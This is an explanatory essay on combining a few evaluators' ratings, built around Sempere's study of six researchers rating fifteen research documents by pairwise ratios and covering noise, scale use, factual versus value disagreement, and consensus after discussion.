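# Combining the ratings of a few evaluators: factual disagreement, value disagreement and consensus after discussion

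## Background: six researchers rate fifteen pieces of research

Funders, journals and prize committees often ask a few people, called evaluators, how valuable each item in a set is, and then combine their answers. Each answer is a number called a rating, which may be a score, a share of 100 points or a ratio to another item. Aggregation is the rule that turns several people's ratings of an item into one, for example by averaging them. Ratings of the same item can differ a little or by a factor of a thousand. Evaluators may believe different things about what a project achieved, or they may agree on what it achieved but care about different parts of it. Some differences have neither cause, and would change if the same people rated the items again a week later. The meaning of an average and the value of any agreement reached through discussion both depend on why the ratings differ.

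A small study from March 2022 is a good running example because its evaluators knew the subject and one another's work, yet still gave very different ratings. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022), a study done for the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, Nuño Sempere asked six people to rate fifteen documents. EA stands for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. Sempere chose researchers he thought highly of: Fin Moorhouse, Gavin Leech, Jaime Sevilla, Linch Zhang, Misha Yagudin and Ozzie Gooen. He estimated that together they would influence several million dollars of grants. Each spent one to two hours on the task.

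The documents varied widely, from an internet forum comment about setting up a charity and a stub wiki article about the Center for Election Science to Claude Shannon's *The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding text of information theory. The documents in between included a research agenda, several blog posts, a list of organisations and popular books such as *Thinking, Fast and Slow*.

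Sempere hoped to build a unit of research value from the group's combined answers. Forecasters could then predict how valuable the group would find a new project, and funders could pay for it accordingly. The plan required the combined answers to be a decent estimate of the documents' actual value.

### From pairs to one scale

Sempere collected the ratings with his own small web application, which he had described in *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (2021). It shows the user two items with the question "How much more valuable is the first option compared to the second one?" The user types a ratio, such as 10 or 0.01. Leech, for instance, put Shannon's text at 10 times the value of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, and at 1,000 times the value of the research agenda.

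Fifteen documents make 105 possible pairs, but each researcher needed to compare only a few dozen because the application uses merge sort, a standard procedure that orders short lists and then merges them into longer ones. Merge sort also rules out circular rankings, in which a user ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Sempere chose to compare varied pairs, rather than use the simpler method of comparing every document with one fixed document, because varied pairs expose contradictions that the simpler method would hide. For example, a user might say that A is worth twice as much as B, B ten times as much as C, and A a hundred times as much as C, although the first two answers imply that A is worth twenty times as much as C.

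He wanted to measure counterfactual value, roughly what the world gained from a document compared with what would have happened without it. The application did not define "value", so users had to interpret it themselves, and some of the six researchers told him they were unsure what it meant.

To turn the ratios into a scale, Sempere gave one document the value 1. He picked *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, a paper on how measures fail once people start to aim at them, because it was very good without being out of reach and sat near the middle of the range. Every other document then gets its value from chains of ratios that lead to the reference. Suppose a researcher's answers link document B to the reference A in three ways:

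- B is worth 3 times X, X is worth 2 times Y, and Y is worth 10 times A, which makes B worth 3 × 2 × 10 = 60.
- B is worth 5 times N, and N is worth 4 times A, which makes B worth 20.
- The researcher compared B with A directly and answered 25.

Sempere took the geometric mean of the three results, which is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is their sum divided by *n*, which is 35 here. The median is the middle number when they are sorted by size, which is 25 here.

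The geometric mean suits ratios because it gives consistent answers whether B is valued in units of A or A in units of B. When A is valued in units of B, the three chains give 1/60, 1/20 and 1/25. Their geometric mean is again 1/31, but their arithmetic mean is about 1/28, which contradicts the 35 obtained the other way round. However, the geometric mean needs positive numbers, so it can't be used for a document that did harm. Some items also have many more chains than others, as Sempere remarks in the notes to his code, *Utility Tools* (2022), so one careless answer may affect one document's value much more than another's.

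He combined the six researchers' ratings in the same way, with a geometric mean across people. When ratings differ by orders of magnitude (factors of ten), the choice of average greatly affects the result. If three evaluators rate a document at 1, 10 and 10,000, the median is 10, the geometric mean is about 46 and the arithmetic mean is 3,337.

### Similar orderings, different sizes

The six researchers ranked the documents in a fairly similar order, with some exceptions. Zhang ranked one of his own posts well above where the others put it, but gave another of his pieces one of the lower ratings it received. Moorhouse rated the list of organisations higher than the others did, and the group was divided over a collection of failed findings in psychology.

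The raters agreed less about how much more valuable one document was than another. Moorhouse's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so he rated his top document roughly 130,000 times as valuable as his bottom one. Leech's spanned 12.6, a ratio of about four trillion. The average span for the six was 7.6. This disagreement matters more to a funder than a swapped pair in the ranking, because a funder who knows only that A beats B can't tell whether to give A twice as much or to give B nothing.

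Leech defended numbers of this size after a reader, Hauke Hillebrandt, cited an essay's argument that many charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of at most 10 to 100. Leech replied that the wiki stub had 100,000 times fewer readers than *Superintelligence*, bore on an issue more than 1,000 times less important and contained 1,000 times fewer new points. Multiplied together, these factors give a difference of at least eleven orders of magnitude. Such figures are fragile, because an evaluator who accepted all three considerations but made each factor ten times smaller would get a difference a thousand times smaller.

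Some of this range comes from the method of calculation. In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022), the statistician Jonas Moss reanalysed the same answers by fitting each person's ratios together in a regression, where Sempere had averaged over chains. On Moss's estimates, Leech's values span a little under nine orders of magnitude, a ratio of about 500 million. That is still enormous, but it is several thousand times smaller than the earlier figure of four trillion.

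Moss also measured agreement among the six researchers with a concordance coefficient, on which 1 is perfect agreement. He applied it to the logarithms of the values so that each tenfold step counts the same. The group scored 0.70. Leech and Yagudin agreed most, at 0.91, and Moorhouse and Leech least, at 0.40. Moss said he was impressed by the level of agreement, whereas Sempere had found the gaps worrying. Both reactions make sense, because the coefficient compares the gaps between evaluators with the gaps between items. The items range from a forum comment to Shannon's work, so their values differ greatly, and evaluators can differ a hundredfold on a given document and still score well.

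Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, works for any number of evaluators and copes with missing ratings. In *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (2011) Klaus Krippendorff defines it as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed among ratings of the same item and D_e is the disagreement one would expect if chance had matched ratings to items. For numerical scores, disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance gives 0, and evaluators who contradict each other systematically fall below 0. In one of Krippendorff's examples two judges, Meg and Owen, sort ten items into 0 and 1 and agree on six of them. That sounds respectable, but 14 of their 20 answers are 0, so they would have agreed on nearly as many by luck, and alpha is only 0.095.

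### Why Sempere gave up on the aggregate

Sempere had expected consistent ratings, but the researchers disagreed with one another and, when he compared their answers along different chains, with themselves. He thought each researcher might know something about the value of research but report it with errors, in which case combining many comparisons would cancel errors and bring the result closer to the truth. Alternatively, the exercise might be a case of "garbage in, garbage out". He did not settle on either explanation, but he became more sceptical that the individual or combined opinions were good estimates of a ground truth. He wanted better ways of drawing out and combining ratings before anyone built a forecasting system on them. He also warned against concluding too much from about an hour of work per person.

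Moss's figures suggest that the caution was right. His model assumes the first reading, that every document has one true value, which each researcher sees imperfectly. Even so, the 95% confidence interval for the combined value of Shannon's text runs from 44 to 10,740 times the reference paper's. Moss doubted that his model had the uncertainty right. He added that evaluators may differ over what would have happened without Shannon, since someone else might soon have invented information theory, and that some may not have considered the question. In that case, the six may not have been estimating the same quantity.

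Zhang, commenting on the study as one of its subjects, said that he had very little intuition for the counterfactual effect of a piece of research unless he had thought about it deeply. Most of the effect, in his view, depends on whether some quite specific thing happened, such as a funder making a better or worse decision because of a report. (He allowed that this might be an excuse for his own orderings.)

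His difficulty is easier to state in terms of expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* (Wu and Dworkin, 2023) describes a grant reviewer as someone who tries to maximise a quantity of this kind, and notes that common review frameworks leave the values implicit.

Ratings alone may not reveal why evaluators disagree, as an invented example shows. Ana thinks a report has a 1% chance of leading a funder to a grant worth 1,000 units of good, and will otherwise do 1 unit of good. Her expected value is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 1, or about 11. Ben puts the chance at 0.1%, which gives about 2. Chloe accepts Ana's 1% but thinks the grant would be worth only 100 units, so her rating is also about 2. Ben has a factual disagreement with Ana, which is about what the world is like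 or how probable something is. Chloe has a value disagreement with her, which is about how good the same outcome would be. Records of how often the funder acts on reports might change Ben's mind, but they have no bearing on how Chloe values the grant.

### Leech's proposal

Less than an hour after Sempere posted the study, Leech commented that the researchers should do the same exercise, discuss each of the largest gaps between their ratings and then rate again. He expected more of a consensus the second time, because nobody thinks of all the relevant facts alone. A large gap probably means either that one person has a crucial fact the other lacks or that the two differ in their values. His hypothetical examples of such facts were that only 5% of the people who bought *Thinking, Fast and Slow* had read it, or that more than 40% of the book was false. He added that most value disagreements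 are inert over short periods, though not over years.

Leech's proposed sequence of a private round, a discussion and a second round is close to the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, learn what the others answered and why, and then answer again. Sempere had proposed something similar, with an extra step in which people first resolve their own contradictions, and he tried out a discussion round later that year in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022). The private round records what each person thought before hearing from anyone else. Another reader warned that sharing opinions can make funding more conservative, because people give more weight to the weak points others raise than to the strong ones. Leech replied that the first ratings would still be available, so a funder could allocate part of the money by them,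 or treat the size of the change as a sign of how fragile they had been.

A group has converged if its ratings lie closer together in the second round than in the first, and it has reached a consensus if everyone gives or accepts the same rating. Leech expected the ratings to move in that direction, but he may be wrong. A gap between ratings may come from noise, a slip or a passing mood rather than a difference over facts or values, which leaves little to discuss. Evaluators who differ in their values may have no reason to change their ratings. Even if the group converges, the resulting number may be no better than the average it started with.

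Leech wrote that the procedure fails to the extent that "we're not all equally persuasive, biddable, high-status" ("biddable" means ready to yield). Suppose Ben raises his rating from 2 to 11 after the discussion. He may have learnt something about the funder from Ana, or he may have yielded because she is a senior colleague whose good opinion he needs, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

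## Why two evaluators give different ratings: noise, scale use, facts and values

We know why Ana and Ben differ because the reason is part of the example. Real evaluators usually give only a number, so someone has to work out why their ratings differ. The cause may be noise, or a difference in how they use the scale, how they read the question, what they believe or what they value. Each cause needs its own test, and it makes sense to start with those that involve no real difference of opinion.

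### Evaluators who disagree with themselves

A difference between two evaluators' ratings means little until we know how consistent each evaluator is with their own answers. Sempere's ratios let us check this, because the ratios an evaluator gives for A to B and for B to C should multiply to the ratio they give directly for A to C.

Misha Yagudin's answers were inconsistent. He rated one document 2 times as valuable as a second, the second 100 times as valuable as a third, and the third 2 times as valuable as a fourth. These answers imply that the first document is worth 400 times the fourth, but when he compared the two directly he answered 33. Gavin Leech took particular care to be consistent and mostly succeeded, but Sempere found a pair of documents in Leech's results whose ratio was 10 when calculated one way and 50,000 when calculated another. Neither man can have meant both of his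 figures, so at least part of each discrepancy is noise. If one evaluator's answers can differ by a factor of 5,000, a gap of that size between two evaluators is weak evidence that they hold different views of the pair.

Chains of ratios can reveal contradictions within one sitting, but not a mood that affects every rating in it. Detecting that requires the same person to rate the same items again later. Sempere listed a second sitting among the improvements he wanted to make. Beigh, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of the SICOT Orthopaedic Research Award Selection Process*, retested the prize committee of an international society of orthopaedic surgeons. Eight assessors scored anonymous research applications on ten criteria, then scored them again about three months later.

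The statistic they used, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. Assessors agreed fairly well with their own earlier scores, at 0.705, but agreement between different assessors was only 0.289 in the first round and 0.190 in the second. The comparison is rough, because the within-person results come from only eight people and range from 0.17 to 0.99. Still, passing moods can't explain most of the disagreement on that committee, so the assessors differed in some way that lasted three months.

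Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use "noise" for some of these lasting differences too. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the three types they distinguish. Level noise is one judge's habit of scoring higher or lower than others. Pattern noise is a judge's own reaction to particular cases, such as being harsh on quantitative proposals. Occasion noise is the variation in the scores one judge would give the same case on different days. Only occasion noise is certain to be unrelated to beliefs or values. A reviewer who is always harsh on quantitative proposals may believe, perhaps correctly, that they tend to fail.

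### The same opinion in different numbers

Most forms don't fix what a 3 or a 5 means, so two reviewers who see the same merits in a proposal may give it different scores. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) looked for this by comparing scores with the reviewers' stated reasons. They recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, and collected ratings and written critiques from 43 reviewers of the same 25 applications. The critiques were written before any panel discussion, which Pier (2017) had studied.

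The researchers counted the strengths and weaknesses in each critique. Each reviewer was consistent in turning a number of weaknesses into a score, but reviewers were not consistent with one another, even though all had received the same instructions. For instance, one might give an excellent score to a proposal with three listed weaknesses, while another might give a middling score.

This suggests a way to test for differences in scale use. If two critiques make much the same points but the scores differ, the reviewers are probably using the scale differently. In this study, though, scale use was only part of the problem, because the reviewers' critiques also disagreed.

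The applications were also unusually hard to tell apart. NIH had eventually funded all of them, one batch at the first attempt and the other after revision (Hamilton 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). Coefficients of agreement fall when the items are alike, even if the reviewers' scores are close together. Hesselberg and colleagues found this at the Foundation Dam, one of four Norwegian funders in their study. Its reviewers' scores were the closest together in points, but their reliability was the lowest of the four because nearly all the applications got similar scores. Agreement can look quite different when measured in points. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that three independent raters of a typical proposal for the European Union's Marie Curie research grants differed from their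 own average by only 5.4 points on a scale of 100.

Comparing ratings with rankings is another way to find out how much scale use matters. Rankings remove differences in scale use, because a strict reviewer and a lenient one can put the same applications in the same order. In *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications*, reliability in the first phase of a competition was 0.54 for reviewers' ratings and 0.59 for their rankings. In the second phase it was 0.25 for ratings and 0.38 for rankings. Rankings were modestly more reliable, but some of the improvement may have come from requiring reviewers to break ties, which made them state preferences that their ratings had left out.

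Hesselberg and colleagues tried a statistical version on a much larger scale. They had 134,991 reviews with scores from 1 to 7, of which about 89,000 were fit for the main analysis. The average review was 0.57 points from the mean for its application. When they adjusted each reviewer's scores for general strictness or leniency, disagreement fell by about 0.009 points, or 1.5%. At these funders, then, hardly any of the disagreement came from some reviewers being generally stricter than others.

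Adjustments of this kind are riskier when the numbers have a definite meaning. Leech's values for the fifteen documents covered a far wider range than Moorhouse's. A reader of the study, Vasco Grilo, suggested using z-scores, which express each value as its distance from the evaluator's average, in units of that evaluator's standard deviation. That would make the two ranges about equally wide. But unlike "6 out of 7", "a thousand times as valuable" is a specific claim about relative value, and Leech had given reasons for ratios of that size. Rescaling would remove a considered opinion as readily as a careless habit of typing large numbers.

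Sempere's use of the Goodhart paper as his unit can create another gap of this type. If one evaluator thinks that paper is a tenth as good as the other evaluators do, but agrees with them about every other document, that evaluator's ratings of the other documents will be ten times higher than theirs. This case is easy to recognise because the gap is the same factor for each of those documents and disappears when they are compared with one another.

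### Answers to different questions

Sempere had left "value" undefined, which confused some of the six researchers. He wrote that if he repeated the study, he would make everyone use the same notion, either counterfactual, total or Shapley value. Total value includes everything that came of a document, while counterfactual value excludes what would have come about anyway. Shapley value credits each contributor to a joint achievement with what they add on joining the others, averaged over all the orders in which the contributors could have joined. Two people could agree about the history and importance of information theory and still rate Shannon's text very differently if one had total value in mind and the other counterfactual value.

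Criteria that sound more specific don't always help evaluators agree. *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review* (Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues, 2018) describes an earlier study of what scholars mean by originality. Humanists and social scientists both prized it, but humanists tended to look for original data or a new overall approach, and social scientists for new methods.

The philosopher David Chalmers calls a disagreement of this sort a verbal dispute. In *Verbal Disputes* he proposes a test called the method of elimination, in which the parties stop using the suspect word and try to state what they still disagree about. The six researchers could have dropped "value" and asked how much worse off the world would be if nobody had ever written the document. Any difference between their ratings that then disappeared would have been about the word. If they still disagreed,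 the method would have helped them state more clearly what they disagreed about.

Valerie Belton and Jacques Pictet classified such causes in 1997, in work on how groups can decide between options judged on several criteria. As Mohammadi, Tamburri and Rezaei summarize it in *Unveiling and unraveling aggregation and dispersion fallacies in group MCDM* (2023), group members may differ because of uncertainty, conflict or misunderstanding. Uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant information or a poorly structured problem, conflict from different values or priorities, and misunderstanding from different perspectives and partial information. Uncertainty and misunderstanding are hard to tell apart because both involve missing information, but they can sensibly be distinguished by their remedy. The group needs research if no member has the relevant fact, but discussion may be enough if each member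 has part of it. The classification does not cover noise or scale use, so it fits best once those have been ruled out.

### Beliefs and values in one formula

An evaluator who rates a project by its expected value combines two sets of numbers. If *s* stands for an outcome, the rating that evaluator *i* gives is

R_i = Σ p_i(s) × v_i(s)

where p_i(s) is the probability that *i* assigns to the outcome, v_i(s) is how good *i* holds it to be, and Σ means adding up over all the outcomes. Two evaluators have a factual disagreement if their *p*s differ and a value disagreement if their *v*s differ, and they can easily have both. The *v*s must be in a common unit, or a difference in units will look like a difference in values.

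The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson made a similar distinction in the 1940s between disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true, and in attitude when their desires or preferences can't all be satisfied. Both kinds also require at least one of them to want the difference settled. His examples include a museum curator who wants to buy contemporary pictures while some of the advisers prefer old masters.

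The encyclopedia illustrates the distinction with an example that could come from a grant committee. If two researchers both want to cure a disease but differ over whether a certain treatment would do it, they disagree in belief. If they agree that one treatment would cure one disease and a second treatment another, but there is money for only one and they differ over which disease to fight, they disagree in attitude. People can disagree in both ways at once, and Stevenson thought that moral disputes almost always involve both. In a wage dispute, for example, the union and the company want different things, and they may also differ over how much the cost of living has risen.

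His distinction does not match the formula exactly. First, an attitude is being for or against something, so two reviewers who both favour a project agree in attitude, even if one values its success ten times as much as the other does. Second, a person's attitude toward a whole project may depend entirely on what he expects it to achieve, whereas in the formula *v* applies to outcomes and the project's rating is the result. The first pair of researchers might therefore disagree in attitude about funding the treatment, although they value every outcome alike.

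Stevenson also held that beliefs and attitudes affect each other. Employees who learn what their chief executive earns may start to disapprove of her, and people who want to win the lottery may come to believe that they will. This makes it hard to measure the *p*s and *v*s separately, because a reviewer who badly wants a project to work may overestimate its chance of success, and the effect of that wish is then recorded as a belief.

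### Swapping one evaluator's numbers for the other's

With both sets of numbers, we can work out what one evaluator's rating would have been with the other's beliefs, or with the other's values. In an invented example, Dana and Emil rate a trial of a new drug. If the drug works, it will spare 1,000 people a year of illness each, and if it fails, it will achieve nothing. They use one ordinary published paper as their unit of value.

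Dana gives the drug a 10% chance and thinks that a year of illness avoided is worth as much as one paper. Success is therefore worth 1,000 to her, and her rating is 100. Emil gives the drug a 2% chance and thinks a year of illness avoided is worth a tenth of a paper. Success is worth 100 to him, and his rating is 2. The gap is 98. The four possible combinations of their numbers are these:

| | Dana's probability (10%) | Emil's probability (2%) |
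|---|---|---|
| Dana's values (success = 1,000) | 100 | 20 |
| Emil's values (success = 100) | 10 | 2 |

If we start with Dana's rating of 100 and swap in Emil's probability, the rating falls to 20, so the factual disagreement seems to explain 80 points of the 98-point gap and the value disagreement the other 18. If we swap in Emil's values first instead, the rating falls to 10, so the value disagreement seems to explain 90 points and the factual disagreement only 8.

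Whichever swap comes first gets most of the credit, because lowering the chance of success takes away more points when success is worth more. Of the 98 points, 72 exist only because Dana and Emil differ on both probability and value (a difference of 0.08 times a difference of 900). Nothing in the case determines which disagreement should get those 72 points. One fair convention is to average the two orders, which assigns 44 points to facts and 54 to values. This is Shapley's rule again, applied to causes instead of contributors.

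The order stops mattering here if we measure the gap as a ratio. Dana's rating is 50 times Emil's, and whichever we swap first, the probabilities contribute a factor of 5 and the values a factor of 10. But this depends on only one outcome having any value. Suppose both evaluators think a failed trial would still be worth 5 papers for its data. Their ratings become 104.5 and 6.9, and differences over facts account for a factor of 4.2 if we swap the probabilities first and 2.1 if we swap them second. So anyone who reports that "most" of a gap is factual should also report the order, or give both results.

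For a group that is about to talk, it may be more useful to ask how much disagreement would remain if the members agreed on the facts but kept their values. In the simpler case, with one valuable outcome, if Dana and Emil agreed on a 5% chance, she would rate the trial at 50 and he would rate it at 5. Their ratings would differ by a factor of 10 whatever probability they agreed on.

The test needs numbers that evaluators rarely write down, but it can be run in conversation by asking Emil what he would rate the trial if he were sure it had a 10% chance. Either way, people may invent probabilities and values to fit a rating they reached by instinct. A partial safeguard is to collect the overall rating first and the probabilities and values some time later, then check whether these multiply to roughly the same rating. If they don't, the evaluator's own inconsistency may be larger than the difference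 between evaluators that the test is meant to explain. Another option is to ask some people for the probabilities and others for the values.

### Cases that resist the division

Emil's low value for a year of illness avoided may come from a belief about what papers lead to. Suppose he values papers because he thinks research prevents illness in the long run, at a rate of ten years of illness for every ordinary paper. Then he and Dana may care about exactly the same thing and disagree about the effects of papers. His *v* for a paper would be an expected value that already includes his probabilities for those effects. The result of the swap therefore depends on where the list of outcomes stops, and a list that stops early will count some beliefs as values. One can check for this by asking Emil whether he would still want the paper if he were sure that nothing would ever come of it.

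Reviewers who weigh the criteria on a review form differently may disagree about facts or about values. Abdoul, Perrey and colleagues (2012), in *Peer Review of Grant Applications*, interviewed reviewers for French funds that support hospital research. Of the 34 reviewers, 12 thought originality the most important criterion, 10 chose methodology and 4 feasibility, while some weighted every criterion equally. These differences may be partly factual. Feasibility matters mainly because it affects the chance of success, and a reviewer who puts originality first may just believe that original projects produce the most valuable results.

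Evaluators can also differ in their attitude to risk, which the formula leaves out. A sure gain of 10 units and a 1% chance of 1,000 have the same expected value, but some people prefer the sure gain, even though they may agree with everyone else about the odds and about how good each outcome would be. The evaluators' ratings would then still differ after both swaps. This difference seems closer to one of values than of beliefs, since no evidence about the project would remove it. A cautious reviewer may express that caution by stating a lower probability, so it helps to ask about a lottery with known odds, where reviewers can disagree only about the gamble.

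The reviewers in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* scored short summaries of proposals on a scale where 1 is best. For a safe proposal, 55% gave the most common score, but only 30% gave the most common score for a version with a risky approach. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.93 to 1.35. The reviewers may have differed in how likely they thought the approach was to work, or in how much risk they would accept, and the scores can't separate the two. Scores for the safe version were also close to the end of the scale, so they had less room to vary.

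Stevenson noted that many words have both a descriptive meaning, which conveys beliefs, and an emotive meaning, which conveys attitudes. Reviewers often use one such word, "rigorous". The journal *eLife*, in a statement that Teplitskiy and colleagues quote, seeks papers that are "authoritative, rigorous, insightful, enlightening or just beautiful". When two reviewers argue over whether a study is rigorous, they may disagree about what its authors did, about which practices the word covers, or about how much those practices matter. Chalmers's method of setting the disputed word aside works well here. If the reviewers instead ask questions such as whether the study had a control group, they may find that they agree on all the answers and differ only over how much to admire the study.

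The most awkward disputes are about what counts as evidence. *PLOS ONE* tells its reviewers to judge only whether a paper is scientifically valid, not whether it is important or novel, but they still often disagree. Teplitskiy and colleagues examined the reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted there, and the reliability was 0.19, towards the lower end of the 0.10 to 0.40 that they found typical of peer review. Reviewers also gave better scores to authors who were closer to them in the co-author network, by about 0.11 points per step on a scale from 1 to 4. Favouritism could explain this for direct collaborators, but it is a less likely explanation for co-authors of co-authors, who had little to gain and still gave higher scores than more distant reviewers did. The researchers think that scientists in the same school of thought share assumptions about what makes a result believable.

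Reviewers in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)* had an even more explicit task, judging the strength of the evidence in published studies of pandemic policies. Three people read each study independently. Krippendorff's alpha for the overall judgement was only 0.16. It was 0.59 for a question about graphs, but 0.15 for a question that calls for more judgement, whether other changes at the same time might explain the result.

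All of this affects the *p*s in the formula, because someone who trusts a method will put a higher probability on what it shows. More data may not settle such a dispute, since the reviewers disagree about what data can show. Part of the dispute may also be about values. A reviewer's standard of evidence for calling a claim established depends on how bad it would be to accept a false claim, compared with rejecting a true one. Asking reviewers how probable the claim is, instead of whether it is established, removes the part about values.

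### Would the facts settle it?

Leech expected discussion to bring the ratings closer because many large gaps come from a missing fact. There are decent reasons, at least for research, to make the stronger claim that most apparent disputes about value are really about facts. People who evaluate research tend to share broad aims, such as better health or truer beliefs, and they value most projects as means to those aims. The largest multipliers in their estimates also tend to be factual. Leech defended his ratios by citing the number of readers and the number of new points in a text, which anyone can count in principle. Two sensible people can easily differ by a factor of a thousand on the probability of a rare success.

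Values can differ by as much, though. An evaluator who counts everyone yet to be born may multiply a benefit by billions where a colleague counts only the living. And Stevenson's examples show that some disputes survive agreement on the facts. One of them is a boy called John, whose mother wants to keep him from playing football because it is dangerous. He agrees with her about the danger and wants to play anyway. The researchers with one budget and two curable diseases are in the same position, as they already agree about what each treatment would do. Stevenson concluded that the growth of knowledge might leave many disputes about values "permanently unsolved". (Yale refused him tenure, apparently over this conclusion, which was unwelcome just after the Second World War.)

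He thought that agreement on the facts could settle some disputes, because a change of belief often changes an attitude, and that people argue about facts for this reason. He also admitted that one of his arguments was weak. People of different generations and communities often hold different moral views. He thought that different attitudes would explain this well, but accepted that different beliefs about the consequences of actions might explain it equally well. A survey that only recorded the different views would not show which explanation was right.

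Nobody has full information, so we can't directly check whether a dispute would vanish under it. The swap is a more modest test, in which each person supposes the other's facts and sees what disagreement remains. The claim that most disputes are factual is plausible for a group like Sempere's, whose members belong to one movement, but much less so for a panel that must weigh one disease against another. Even on factual questions, evaluators can disagree widely. The *PLOS ONE* reviewers were judging validity, which is about as factual as a review can get, and they hardly agreed. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, argues that specialists notice different features of the same work, so their disagreement may be systematic rather than noise or bias. The Norwegian data are consistent with this, since reviewers chosen for their knowledge of the subject disagreed roughly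 15% more than the others, though they may also have had more complex applications.

### When a difference in values makes no difference

Leech's remark that most value disagreements are "inert on short timescales" could mean that people's values do not change during an afternoon's discussion, which is hard to dispute. It could also mean, more interestingly, that people with different values often want the same things in the short term, so the difference in values has little effect on their ratings.

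Whether this is so depends on the set of items. Suppose Dana and Emil keep their values and agree on all the facts about four other projects. Each project will certainly prevent some years of illness and produce some papers.

| Project | Years of illness avoided | Papers | Dana's rating | Emil's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 110 | 20 |
| B | 10 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
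| D | 10 | 40 | 50 | 41 |

Dana and Emil both think A is worth ten times as much as B. The two projects produce health and papers in the same proportion, so the value disagreement doesn't affect this comparison. They also agree that A is better than C, but Dana thinks it is worth about 7 times as much and Emil thinks about 3 times. That difference affects only a funder who divides money in proportion to value. They disagree about whether A or D is better. Dana thinks A is more than twice as good, and Emil thinks D is about twice as good.

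More generally, different weights matter little when items that are strong on one criterion tend to be strong on the others. For the orthopaedic prize committee, Beigh and colleagues report a Cronbach's alpha of 0.926 across ten criteria. (Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the criteria on a form move together and is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha.) If the criteria vary about equally, that figure implies an average correlation of roughly 0.56 between any two of them. If two assessors saw the same scores on two such criteria, and one weighted them 60 to 40 and the other 40 to 60, their totals would correlate at about 0.98, so the difference in weights would hardly matter. However, Beigh and colleagues warn that the criteria may move together because of a halo effect, in which assessors form a general impression and mark every criterion to match. The merits themselves may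 then be much less correlated than the scores, and the weights would matter more if the assessors judged each criterion separately.

Agreement also tends to break down among the finalists. Once a panel has rejected the applications that are weak on everything, the remaining ones have similar totals, so one that is stronger in originality is likely to be weaker in something else. This is the case with projects A and D, and the panel must choose between such applications when it awards the money. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81 to 82% of the weaker cases but only 33 to 35% of the best ones. Values need not be the reason, because near a funding line a small difference in scores is enough to put two reviewers on opposite sides. The same pairs' scores actually differed more on the weaker applications.

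Sempere's six researchers ranked the documents similarly but differed greatly over the ratios. Inert value disagreements would produce this pattern, but so would six people with the same values who use large numbers differently. None of the six stated probabilities and values separately, which would have helped to tell these explanations apart. The table suggests one reason why Leech limited his claim to short periods. Two evaluators may both want a cheap, accurate study today, one to help patients and the other to gain knowledge. They will disagree in later years if new projects help patients more but add less knowledge, or the reverse.

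## What an average of a few ratings means

A funder who has several ratings of a project and needs one number will usually average them, but the same average can mean quite different things. Ana rated the report 11, and Ben and Chloe each rated it 2, so Ana's rating averages 6.5 with either of theirs.

Ana and Ben disagree only about the chance that the report will lead to a good grant. Their average rating, 6.5, is the rating someone would give if they put that chance at 0.55%, midway between her 1% and his 0.1%, so it is an estimate that can be right or wrong. If the funder turns out to act on one such report in 200, the correct rating is 6. Ana's rating was then 5 too high and Ben's 4 too low, so their errors mostly cancel and the average is off by only 0.5. Even if both had erred on the same side, the average would have been no further from the correct rating than their two ratings were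 on average.

Ana and Chloe disagree only about the value of the grant. Anyone who valued it at 550 units, midway between Ana's 1,000 and Chloe's 100, would also rate the report at 6.5, but no record could show that 550 is correct. Their average is a compromise, so it makes more sense to ask whether it is fair to them than whether it is accurate.

### Preferences and value judgments

In *Democracy*, the philosopher Rabinowicz (2011) also distinguishes preferences from value judgments. A preference is what someone wants, while a value judgment is an opinion about which option is better. A person may judge B to be better overall and still prefer A, perhaps because A is better for them. In his simplified picture, a referendum combines preferences and a committee combines judgments.

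The distinction between preferences and judgments matters when some people rank two options equally. Suppose four of six evaluators rank A and B equally and the other two rank A higher. If these are preferences, the group should choose A, because two people prefer it and the other four are indifferent. This applies a strong form of the Pareto principle, the rule that a group must prefer one option to another if all its members do. If the rankings are judgments, however, four people believe that A and B are equally good, and each of their opinions deserves as much weight as each of the other two. Rabinowicz concludes that the group should judge A and B equally good.

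Rabinowicz supports this with a short proof about rules that choose the ranking closest, on average, to the members' own. If the distance between "A above B" and "A and B tied" is *k*, the tie is at an average distance of 2*k*/6 from the six members' rankings, because two of them rank A above B. "A above B" is at an average distance of 4*k*/6, because the other four rank the options as tied. These rules therefore choose the tie, whatever measure of distance they use, though this can fail with more than two options. Rabinowicz allows an exception for a committee that must name a single best option. It should name A, since all six members accept that nothing is better than A, but only four accept this of B.

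Numerical ratings reduce the contrast. If the four rate both projects at 5 and the two rate A at 7 and B at 5, both medians are 5, but the means are 5.67 for A and 5 for B. The mean puts A ahead, as the Pareto principle requires, but the four ties cut its lead from 2 points to 0.67.

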